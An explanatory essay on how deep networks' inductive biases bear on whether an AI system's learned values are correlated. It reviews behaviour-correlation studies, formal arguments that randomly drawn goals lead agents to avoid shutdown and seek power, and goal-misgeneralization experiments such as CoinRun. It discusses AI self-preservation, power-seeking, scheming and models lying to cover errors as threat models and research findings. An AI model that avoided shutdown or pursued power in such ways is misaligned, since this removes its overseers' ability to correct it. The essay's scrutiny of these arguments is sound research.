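# What the inductive biases of deep networks imply about which learned values occur together

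## The question and the ideas it rests on

In machine learning, inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some of the functions that fit its training data over others. Deep neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have strong inductive biases, which researchers have studied mostly to explain why networks predict so well on examples outside their training data. The same biases bear on whether one learned value is evidence of another. If testers find that a newly trained system values honesty with its users, should they think it more likely that it also values the users' safety?

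Most people would assume that knowing some of a new colleague's values tells them something about the others. This is less obvious for AI systems. Several arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, including some theorems about randomly drawn goals, rest on a model called independent assignment, in which the value a system places on one outcome carries no information about the value it places on any other. If this model describes trained networks poorly, testers could use a handful of observations to predict a good deal about behavior they haven't observed, and those predictions could be reassuring or worrying.

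### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers standing for an input, such as the words of a message, into numbers standing for an answer. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and applies a simple fixed operation, such as replacing every negative number with zero. A large language model has billions of weights. With its weights fixed, a network computes one function, which is a rule that gives a definite output for each input. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, therefore describe learning as the search for a good setting of the weights.

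Gradient descent is the method used to search for good weights. The weights start out as random numbers. A training program runs the network on some examples, sums up its errors in a single number, and works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce that number. It adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process. Nobody writes down the rule that results, and the procedure works whether or not anybody understands that rule.

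Language models are trained in stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next fragment of text, so it has to learn to continue both a liar's letter and an honest one. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often conversations in which an assistant replies well. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a reward function scores each one, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward function can be a program that checks whether code runs, or a second network trained on people's ratings.

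### Why data alone never fixes what is learned

The straight line y = x passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and so does the curve y = x³ − 3x² + 3x. At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9, and the three points are no evidence for one value over the other. More generally, y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) fits the points for every number c and gives 3 + 6c at x = 3, so c can be chosen to give any value there. A fourth point would eliminate most of these curves, but infinitely many curves of higher degree would still fit all four points.

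A learner that makes any prediction must therefore rely on something besides the data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples. A bias can be a hard restriction, such as allowing only straight lines. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recommends a softer bias, which allows every curve but penalizes some more than others. Its example adds to the error a penalty on the square of each coefficient, with a larger weight for higher powers of x. Suppose the weights are 2 for x, 4 for x² and 8 for x³. The line's penalty is then 2 and the cubic's is 18 + 36 + 8 = 62, so between these two the learner picks the line. More data can override this preference. If we add the points (3, 9) and (4, 28), which lie on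 the cubic, the line's squared error of 612 far outweighs its smaller penalty, and the learner picks the cubic.

This learner prefers simple curves, but which curves count as simple depends on the terms used to build them. The cubic can also be written as (x − 1)³ + 1, and a learner that built its curves from powers of that expression would need only one term for the cubic but a cube root for the line. Sterkenburg and his co-authors complain that explanations of deep learning often call a function simple and then assume it will predict well, with no theorem to connect the two. Wilson does have a theorem, which bounds a function's error on new cases by its error on the training data plus a term that shrinks as the function's prior weight grows. But the theorem holds for any prior weighting fixed in advance, including one that favours the cubic, so whether a network's preferences suit the world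 depends on the world as well as the network.

Nobody writes down the penalty in a network, and part of the bias comes from how weights translate into functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each setting of a network's weights to the input-output function the network computes with those weights. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and the map determines which function users get.

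Suppose a toy network has two weights, a and b, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1, and its output is a × b × input. The nine possible settings produce only three functions: five settings always output zero, two copy the input, and two flip its sign. All three functions fit a single training example with input 0 and output 0, but weights picked uniformly at random would give the constant zero function five times in nine, because more settings produce it. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) calls these shares (5/9, 2/9, 2/9) the prior over functions. Gradient descent does not pick weights at random, so how closely it follows such a prior has to be tested by experiment.

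The training data can be conversations instead of points. Suppose nobody is in danger in any of the training conversations that test honesty. The rules "answer truthfully and warn of danger" and "answer truthfully and ignore danger" then produce the same replies and earn the same score. Which rule the trained network follows depends on its inductive bias. Its honesty is evidence of concern for safety if most of the weight settings that training can reach and that produce honest replies also produce warnings, but not if only about half of them do.

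### Values and rewards

For testing purposes, a value is a system's stable tendency to favour some outcomes or actions over others. This definition makes no claim about inner experience. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, use a similar definition from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who saw values as standards that guide action and show most clearly when challenged. They measure values by describing a scenario with two possible actions, each backed by a different value, and recording which one the system takes. A system's statements about its values are weaker evidence than its actions. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, point out that a model may call honesty important and then lie to avoid admitting an error.

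Philosophers disagree about whether such tendencies amount to desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that language-based agents could have desires if desires are simply dispositions to behave and reason in certain ways, but may not if desire is tied to the workings of human psychology. The question about honesty and safety can be studied without settling this disagreement, since it concerns what systems do.

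A value is a tendency of the trained system, so it is also different from a reward, which is a number in the training program. An essay on the AI Alignment Forum, *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives the example of rewarding an agent for picking up trash. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the pick-up, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. It does not give the agent a belief about how good a clean room is, or a wish for more reward.

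In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert partner visited them in the correct order, and the agent received a reward for each correct visit. Following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order were therefore the same behaviour in training, much as the line and the cubic agreed on three points. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order. The agent had learned to follow its partner, even though the reward function was correct throughout. It kept following and collected heavy negative reward, worse than if it had stood still, despite being able to observe its past rewards.

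A system could still come to value reward. A reply titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* objects that training can produce a network that itself runs a reward-seeking procedure, and that no hard line separates the methods that do this from those that don't. That seems right, so whether a system values reward is another thing to measure.

### Correlated and independent values

Imagine eight trained systems and four outcomes. A "yes" means that the system tends to bring the outcome about.

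| System | User hears the truth | User stays safe | System avoids shutdown | Reply is short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | no | no | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | yes | yes |

Four of the eight systems protect users, so a system picked at random has an even chance of doing so. Among truthful systems, the chance is three in four, so truthfulness and safety are correlated here. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Because exactly half of the systems have each trait, it equals the share of truthful systems that protect users minus the share of other systems that do, or 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Truthfulness and avoiding shutdown have a correlation of −0.5. Truthfulness and short replies are independent, because half of the truthful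 systems and half of the others write short replies.

A value cluster is a set of values that tend to appear, strengthen and weaken together. Safety and shutdown avoidance are independent, even though truthfulness correlates with both, so one correlated pair is not enough to establish a cluster, and the full table of pairwise correlations is needed.

Petrova and Burden filled in such a table by testing 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. Another model scored the conduct from 1 to 5. The average correlation between two behaviours across the models was 0.54, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. A single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation. Self-preservation was an outlier, but its most negative correlation with any other behaviour was −0.26, which is hard to distinguish from zero with only 24 models.

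So testers who saw honest conduct in one of these models had reason to expect good conduct elsewhere. The cause of this pattern is less clear. The factor correlated at 0.72 with a general index of capability, so capability may account for about half of its variance. A developer that works hard on one kind of good conduct also probably works hard on the others, a possibility that Petrova and Burden raise. That would make different kinds of good conduct occur together even if networks had no tendency to bundle values.

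Within one company the pattern is much weaker. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests and found an average rank correlation of 0.107. Shuffled scores gave between −0.019 and 0.029, so the effect is probably real. Removing the part that tracked capability lowered the average to 0.063. The tests had different formats and graders, which tends to lower correlations, and models from one developer may differ less from one another. Still, 0.54 and 0.107 are too far apart for either to be quoted as the degree to which AI values correlate.

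Liu and co-authors trained separate copies of four base models, each towards one of 49 values, using two training methods, and measured the effect on 66 values. They scored each effect as the share of the remaining room for improvement that training closed, so 0.5 means that half of the shortfall disappeared and a negative score means that the model moved away from the value. In Qwen-3-8B, preference training produced an average score of 0.33 for the target value and 0.18 for the other values, with individual scores as low as −0.79. The pattern of which values moved together was similar in all eight combinations of model and method, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. Since the researchers chose what each copy learned, a developer's general diligence cannot explain the changes in the other values. But all the models were pretrained on text that people wrote, so the changes could come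 from that text as easily as from anything in the networks.

In the same study, values with similar written descriptions were barely more likely to move together (the correlation between similarity and spillover was 0.05). Similarity in the network's internal activity while it acted on the values predicted spillover much better, with a correlation of 0.45. Honesty and harmlessness may sometimes be similar in this internal sense. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) found only weak overlap between most pairs of values inside the models it examined, but a relatively high correlation between honesty and harmlessness in Qwen3-4B.

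### Three claims to keep apart

Evidence about learned values can support any of three claims, and writers slide easily between them:

1. A system's values are consistent with one another. It does not prefer truth to flattery, flattery to brevity and brevity to truth, and its choices survive a change of wording.
2. Values are correlated across systems, so that knowing one of a system's values changes the odds on another.
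3. The values are the ones people want.

Systems can have consistent preferences without their values being correlated. If each of a thousand systems is given a separately drawn random number for each of the four outcomes in the table, and always chooses the outcome with the higher number, then every system is perfectly consistent, because one that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Yet knowing the number a system attaches to truth doesn't help predict the number it attaches to safety. The values are again assigned independently, which no test of consistency would reveal.

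Values can also be correlated without being good. If every "yes" in the truth and safety columns became a "no", and every "no" a "yes", the correlation would still be 0.5. In a population where half the systems were truthful and protective and the other half deceitful and dangerous, it would be 1. Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in general, is an unwanted correlation. Training for a good trait can also produce a bad one. Liu and his colleagues cite work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In Petrova and Burden's study, where the average correlation was 0.54, all three Mistral models passed fewer than half of the scenarios. Their low scores across the board raised the correlation, just as the high scores of Anthropic's Claude models did.

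## Arguments that treat goals as random draws, and the CoinRun test

People who know nothing about a future system's goals often model them as a random draw. Two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom encourage this. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system of any intelligence could have any goal, such as computing digits of π or making paperclips. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, survival, resources, better technology and protection of the goal itself are useful for achieving a great many goals. If both are true, we might be able to predict dangerous conduct without knowing a system's goal. Several researchers have tried to formalize this argument, and the result depends heavily on what they assume about the draw.

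### Gallow's randomly sampled desires

The most explicit version comes from Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, which grants the random draw for the sake of argument and works out what follows. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. A "world" is a complete way that things could turn out, and Sia's desires give each world W a number, D(W), which is higher the better that world satisfies them. Sia always picks the act with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of these numbers weighted by how probable the act makes each world. We don't know Sia's desires, so Gallow spreads probability over all the possible ones, subject to three conditions:

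- Equal expectations: we expect every world to satisfy Sia's desires to the same degree, μ.
- Symmetry: for each world, a value at least x above μ is as likely as a value at least x below it.
- Independence: learning how much Sia values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values the others.

The independence condition is independent assignment applied to whole worlds. Gallow justifies the three conditions by arguing that someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis shouldn't favour some kinds of desire over others. That supports equal expectations well enough, but is a weaker reason for independence. Someone can be neutral about whether Sia likes truth or lies and still think that, if Sia likes truth on Monday, it probably likes truth on Tuesday.

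Gallow derives from these conditions that, for any two acts A and B, Sia is just as likely to prefer A to B as to prefer B to A (Proposition 3). So if Sia's only options are to protect itself or shut itself down, it is equally likely to prefer either one. This already counts against the view that random goals make self-preservation the likely choice.

With three or more acts, the odds can become uneven. Suppose an act leads to the worlds W₁, W₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, so its expected utility is p₁D(W₁) + p₂D(W₂) + …. If the values of the worlds are independent and our uncertainty about each has standard deviation σ, the variance of this sum is σ²(p₁² + p₂² + …). Its standard deviation is then σ times √(p₁² + p₂² + …), the length of the act's probability vector. That length is 1 if the result is certain, about 0.707 if two worlds are equally likely, and 0.5 if four are.

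Proposition 4 also assumes that the values follow normal distributions with the same mean, μ, and the same spread, and that no world could result from two different acts, so that Sia may care which act it performed. An act's chance of being the best then increases with the length of its vector. Averaging over several worlds brings an act's expected utility closer to μ, and an act near the average is seldom better than all the others. An act whose result is certain tends to have an expected utility further from μ, so it is more likely to be the best and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being the best.

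Gallow concludes that random desires produce a small bias towards acts that leave less to chance. This is not really the bias that Bostrom described. For example, an agent that improves its own intelligence may be less able to foresee what it will do afterwards, so self-improvement could leave more to chance.

### Putting correlation into the model

A small example illustrates the effect of correlation. Act A leads to one world for certain. Act B leads to either of two other worlds at even odds, and act C leads to either of two more, also at even odds. The values of the five worlds are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ.

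A's expected utility has variance σ², and B's and C's each have variance σ²/2. A is best when it leads both B and C. Its lead over each has variance 1.5σ². The two leads share A's variance of σ², so their correlation is 1/1.5, or 2/3. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation r are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), so A is best with probability about 36.6%. B and C are each best with probability about 31.7%.

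Suppose the two worlds B might bring about are much alike, and so are the two that C might bring about. Sia will probably value similar worlds similarly. We can record this in a covariance matrix S, which has one row and one column for each world and whose entries give the covariance between the values of each pair. The variance of an act's expected utility is then p′Sp, the sum of all the entries of S, each multiplied by the probabilities of its two worlds. When the values are independent, S has σ² along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula reduces to Gallow's σ²(p₁² + p₂² + …).

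With a correlation of 0.8 within each pair, the variance for B is ¼(1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8)σ², or 0.9σ². This is close to the variance of σ² for a single certain world, so A loses most of its advantage.

| Correlation within B's pair and C's pair | Spread of B and of C | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.32σ | 43.2% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| 0 | 0.71σ | 36.6% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
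| 0.8 | 0.95σ | 33.8% | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| 1 | σ | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

So Proposition 4 depends on independence. Whether an act "leaves less to chance" in the relevant sense depends on how much the values Sia assigns to its possible results differ, and we can't learn that by counting the results.

Proposition 3 still holds for correlated values if they are jointly symmetric. We measure every value from μ, so that the average is zero. Joint symmetry then means that reversing the sign of every value at once leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A's lead over B is a weighted sum of the values, so under joint symmetry a lead of +2 is exactly as likely as a lead of −2, and neither act has the advantage. Independent symmetric values are jointly symmetric, and so are normal values with equal means and any covariance matrix. We therefore can't tell from correlation alone which of two acts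 a system leans towards.

A symmetric distribution for each value separately would not be enough. For example, the values of two worlds could be 0 and −1, 1 and 0, or −1 and 1, with equal probability. Each world's value is then equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, but the first world has the higher value two times in three.

Correlation matters more once testers have observed one of Sia's values. Suppose they learn that Sia values one world at one σ above average. If her values for different worlds are independent, the odds that she prefers one of any two other worlds stay even. But if one of those two worlds has a correlation of 0.8 with the tested world and the other is unrelated to both, the testers should expect her value for the correlated world to be 0.8σ above average, with a remaining variance of 0.36σ². The probability that she prefers it to the unrelated world is then about 75%. If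 the tested world had been one σ below average, the probability would be about 25%.

### Plans and the value of having options

In a decision with many steps, A and B in Proposition 3 are whole plans, which limits what the proposition shows about power. In *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, Jeremy Gillen objects that we want to know about kinds of plan. He imagines one plan that makes a million small changes to the world, and another that improves technology first and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Random desires may well favour each plan equally often, but almost every best plan could still begin by improving technology.

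Suppose one opening move allows a single plan, another allows nine, and the ten plans have independent values with the same distribution. Each plan is equally likely to be the best, so the second opening leads to the best plan nine times in ten.

In the discussion under his draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow grants that Sia is somewhat biased towards early choices that keep more plans available. He adds that such plans may also be less predictable, which counts against them under Proposition 4, and says he doesn't know which bias would be stronger in Gillen's example. Gillen seems right that Proposition 3 doesn't settle the matter, because the case for power-seeking has always rested on the number of plans that power makes possible.

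In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that made that idea precise. Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Their setting has a finite number of states and acts that move an agent between them. The agent collects a reward in each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies which act to take in each state. Each policy produces a list of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of the entries in this list, each multiplied by the reward in that state.

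A state offers at least as many options as another if its set of possible visit lists contains a copy of the other's, after we swap some state labels. Turner and his co-authors define a state's power as the average value an optimal agent could obtain from it, excluding the reward for the current state and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ to keep the number finite. They prove that a state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions. They also prove that, when two actions lead into separate regions and the first region contains a copy of the second, moving into the first is optimal at least as often as moving into the second.

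"Most" here means most of the reward functions we can get by reassigning the same rewards among the states. In an example from Thorstad, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. It values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two states in the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it goes right, and if we swap it with one of the 2s, it goes left. More of the rearrangements lead the agent into a room than lead it to shut down, because the rooms contain more states that can receive a high reward.

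These theorems are mathematically sound, but they count rearrangements of rewards and don't give their probabilities. To conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, we must also assume that training was about equally likely to produce each rearrangement. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, and that facts about rearranged rewards tell us little about what it will do.

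### Exchangeable goals and Dreamland

The added assumption is exchangeability, which means that the distribution over goals stays the same when we swap the values of any two outcomes. Values drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability doesn't require independence. For example, a common factor, such as how much the system cares about anything at all, could contribute to every outcome's value and correlate all the values equally.

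Consider a very patient agent that can shut down or settle permanently in any of three other states. The four values are normal, with equal means and equal spreads. The chance that shutdown is the best of the four depends on the correlations as follows:

| Which values are correlated | Exchangeable? | Shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 25% |
| Every pair, at 0.8 | yes | 25% |
| Only the three other states with one another, at 0.8 | no | 39.2% |
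| Only shutdown and one other state, at 0.8 | no | 20.3% |

In all four rows, shutdown is as likely to be better than any single alternative as worse, as Proposition 3 requires. The middle rows have equally strong correlations but differ in how often shutdown is best, so the result also depends on which states resemble each other. If the three other states were perfect copies of one another, shutdown would be best half the time, no matter how many more copies were added.

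Thorstad makes this point with an invented place called Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent can only do harmless things, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the two rooms offer, and Turner's theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going there. By this reasoning, engineers could make agents safe by making Dreamland large enough.

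A defender of the theorem could accept this, in which case the danger has an easy solution. Or the defender could reply that any sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are nearly the same and value them nearly the same. Thorstad sympathizes with this second reply, as I suspect most readers will, but it gives up the method of counting states. If a thousand ways of counting sheep amount to roughly one option, a thousand ways of staying switched on might also amount to far fewer than a thousand.

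This means we can't infer much from the number of outcomes until we find out which ones the agent treats as alike. A trained agent might still not accept shutdown, because it could regard shutdown and Dreamland as equally pointless and value its many tasks for quite different reasons.

Thorstad also questions whether an agent that would find something useful will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Whether an AI system that finds power useful would have comparable scruples depends partly on how values are correlated, for example on whether training that instils honesty and concern for users usually instils restraints on the use of power too. An exchangeable distribution gives no special reason to expect those restraints in particular.

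### Goals that fit the training data

The arguments so far concern goals drawn from all possible goals, but developers don't build systems that way. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar accounted for training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that the agent ends up with one of the training-compatible goals, which are all the goals under which the behaviour learned in training would be optimal.

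The argument then puts the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move to one of n other states and stay there. It assumes that the training data don't constrain the rewards of these n + 1 states. If a training-compatible goal gives shutdown the highest reward, swapping that reward with the reward of one of the n other states produces a goal that favours that state instead. The new goal is also compatible, because it agrees with the old one everywhere in training. Each compatible goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that don't. If all of these goals are equally likely, a sufficiently patient agent avoids shutdown with probability n/(n + 1), which is 90% when there are nine alternatives.

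Training makes no difference to the last step, because the swap changes only rewards that played no part in training. But learners prefer some of the functions that fit their data, as with the line and the cubic. A network that has learned to value certain outcomes will give some value to new outcomes that resemble them, so the swap may turn a goal that the network would readily learn into one that it would hardly ever learn. The two goals should then no longer get equal weight, even though both remain compatible with training.

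Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a similar symmetry in a more general setting. It assumes that the distribution over goals is permutation-invariant, or exchangeable, meaning that relabelling the outcomes doesn't change it. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power.

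None of these arguments requires values to be independent, so showing that they are correlated doesn't refute the arguments. To refute them, the pattern of correlations has to differ from one pair of outcomes to another. It almost certainly does if systems value similar outcomes alike, because a swap can then move a high value from an outcome surrounded by others of its kind to one surrounded by things the system dislikes. The same objection applies to counting arguments about scheming, where an AI system behaves well in training to serve some other goal.

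### Choosing a better distribution

Readers of Gallow's draft noticed the problem early. One commenter found the independence condition counterintuitive, since worlds that share features should have related values. Another agreed that real systems would violate it strongly, and suggested using a Gaussian process with a nontrivial covariance function. A Gaussian process draws a whole function at random so that its values at any set of points are jointly normal, and the covariance function sets how strongly the values at any two points are related. Wide neural networks with random weights behave very much like Gaussian processes, so the suggestion has some basis in deep learning as well as being mathematically convenient.

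Gallow told a different critic that anyone who rejects his distribution should say which one to use instead. He had picked the most natural one he could find, to be charitable to the people who say that random goals lead to power-seeking. This is a fair answer to those people, but it doesn't help anyone predict what a real system will value. Another commenter on the draft argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that actual training produces, and that it isn't obviously malign. It isn't obviously benign either, and nobody can derive it from the definition of a goal.

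A bias towards simple goals might even make power-seeking more likely. "Make as many paperclips as possible" has a short description, as do many other goals that add up some quantity over time. An agent with such a goal does better by lasting longer and controlling more resources. An arbitrary goal about the entire history of the universe usually has a much longer description, and might reward an agent for useless actions at particular times. A strong enough bias towards simplicity could therefore give power-seeking goals most of the probability.

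This is a conjecture, and some goals that count against it are also simple. "Make one paperclip and stop" and "do what the user asks" are both about as short as the first description. The argument also assumes that a goal with a short description in English is easy for a network to learn, but that depends on the network's parameter-function map and on what it has already learned. We therefore can't determine by reasoning alone which goals a preference for simplicity makes more likely, which is a good reason to look at what trained agents have done.

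### Two goals that coincided in training

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which an agent runs and jumps from left to right past obstacles and enemies, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin always at the far right end. An agent whose goal was to get the coin would have behaved the same on these levels as one whose goal was to reach the end. Both goals were therefore training-compatible, and more training on such levels could not have distinguished them.

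The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents could still avoid enemies and jump over gaps, but they generally ran to the end of the level and made no effort to get the coin when it was elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but no longer pursues the goal its designers intended. The agent that kept following a bad guide around the coloured spheres failed in the same way.

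Langosco and his co-authors also varied the training levels. Putting the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of them considerably reduced the failures, which a huge number of levels with the coin in its usual place had not done. On the changed levels, an agent could run to the end without being rewarded, so pursuing the two goals had different results.

The experiment is small and now old, but it bears on the random-draw model. If training had selected "get the coin" or "reach the end" at random with equal odds, about half of the agents would have gone for the coin when it was moved. Instead, the agents strongly favored reaching the end, probably because "keep going right" works from the first moment of every level, whereas the coin comes into view only near the end, so the cue for running right was available far more often. This explanation depends on both the game and the learner, and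 counting compatible goals would not have revealed it.

The result is equally a problem for the hope that values which go together in training will stay together. The coin and the end of the level were perfectly correlated in the training levels, but the agents acquired a firm tendency towards only one of them. In Gaussian process terms, the two outcomes were similar in the data but apparently not in the network, and similarity in the network is what matters for whether values are learned together.

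In another game from the same work, agents had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. As Thorstad describes the result, the agent learned to collect keys as a goal in its own right, alongside the goal of opening chests. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Here the two goals did arise together, because the agent had always needed a key to open a chest. They conflicted only when it could pursue one at the expense of the other, so a tester who had watched it in the training levels would have seen no sign of a problem.

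In one of the original maze tasks, agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, and then had to choose between an object with the right colour and one with the right shape. They seemed to prefer colour. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the task and ran them for over 10 million episodes. They traced the behaviour to agents detecting the object through one particular colour channel of the image, a choice they call arbitrary. Agents trained identically except for the random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights, could end up with different preferences.

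The random-draw model is therefore partly right, since chance does play a part, but the agents had only a few options, the colour channels that the image format happened to supply. Once an agent relied on one channel, a tester could predict its choices among many new objects. Its preferences for different objects were strongly correlated, even though it had acquired that set of preferences by chance.

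A network may also contain several goals at once. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues, examined a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. The team found that it pursued different goals in different contexts, so a single label such as "wants cheese" or "wants the corner" would describe it badly. They also identified eleven internal channels that tracked the cheese's location, and could partly redirect the agent to other places by changing the activity in those channels.

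Thorstad thinks these results don't carry over very far to language models. A small agent trained only on keys and chests may hoard keys, but a system trained on text about almost every part of human life has encountered many situations in which such goals call for different actions, and it can explain why hoarding the keys would be a mistake. When Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, it rejected the idea. The point about varied training is strong, and the effect of the 2% of altered CoinRun levels supports it. GPT-4o's answer is much weaker evidence because it is a statement rather than an action.

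## Random networks computing Boolean functions, and the argument from counting

The set of functions a very small network might compute is easy to define, unlike the set of goals an AI system might have, so researchers can check whether some functions are more likely than others. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, and a function assigns an output to each one, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions.

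If all of these functions were equally likely, picking one would be the same as flipping a fair coin for each of the 128 combinations. Knowing the output for one combination wouldn't help you guess the output for another. This is the same idea as independent assignment, applied to outputs instead of values.

### Ten billion random networks

The network had two hidden layers of 40 units each, which is large enough to compute almost all of the 2^128 functions. The researchers drew its weights at random up to 10^10 times, without training it, and recorded which function it computed each time. The share of draws that produce a function f is an estimate of its prior probability, P(f).

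With equal odds, 10^10 draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice, since the expected number of matching pairs is about 1.5 × 10^−19. In the experiment some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least common, the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which the function at rank r has probability

P(r) = 1/(r ln N), with N = 2^128.

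The natural logarithm of 2^128 is about 88.7, so the formula gives the top-ranked function a probability of 1/88.7, or about 1.1%. If all functions were equally likely, its probability would be about 3 × 10^−39. The formula also implies that roughly 10^19 functions, or about one in every 3 × 10^19, share half of the total probability.

The formula has no adjustable parameters, which makes the fit impressive. Most of the fit is extrapolation, however, because 10^10 draws can't measure probabilities far below 10^−10. The evidence for the common functions is much firmer. Different ways of drawing the weights barely changed the curve.

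### Why the common functions are simple

The natural measure of a function's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. No procedure can calculate this in general, so the researchers used a substitute based on file compression. They wrote each function's 128 outputs in a fixed order as a string of 0s and 1s. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm cuts the string into "words", making each word as long as it can by copying from what came before. The complexity K(f) is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by log₂(128) = 7. A string of only 0s or only 1s scores 7 by definition. An alternating string has three words (a 0, a 1, and a copy that runs to the end), so it scores 21.

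A theorem from algorithmic information theory then sets a ceiling on how common a function can be:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The ceiling follows from an argument about code lengths. Someone who knows the network's layout and how the weights are drawn could work out P(f) for every function and give the most probable functions the shortest code names. A function with probability 2^−10 would need a name of about ten bits. If the layout is itself easy to describe, the function has a short description and isn't complex, so complex functions must have low probability.

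The ceiling doesn't prove that networks are biased. It would still hold if every function were equally likely, because no function needs much more than 128 bits to describe. It also allows simple functions to be rare. The evidence for the bias came from experiments: in a sample of 10^8 draws, all the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. This measure depends somewhat on the order in which the outputs are listed, but the pattern also appeared with other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function.

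With a bias of this kind, the outputs aren't independent, so the ones we have seen are evidence about the ones we haven't. Suppose we have seen 127 of the 128 outputs and all of them are 0. If every function were equally likely, the last output would still have even odds of being 0 or 1. But the all-0 string has a complexity of 7, while the same string with its last 0 changed to 1 has two words forwards and three backwards, which gives it a complexity of 17.5. If both functions were as common as the ceiling allows, and a were 1, the all-0 function would be 2^10.5, or about 1,400, times as likely as the other. The real odds depend on the network.

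### Weakening the bias

Simplicity bias might exist without being the reason that networks predict well. To test this, researchers have to change the bias and measure how well the networks then predict, but the bias is hard to change in the most common kinds of network. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) changed it in tanh networks, whose units map any number into the range from −1 to 1. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network from a normal distribution and increased its standard deviation from 1 to 8, which makes the network chaotic and weakens its preference for simple functions.

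They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 input combinations until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias made far more errors. On very complex targets, both did badly. They also simulated an unbiased learner, which chose uniformly at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training half. It did no better than chance even on the simplest targets, as expected if the outputs are independent.

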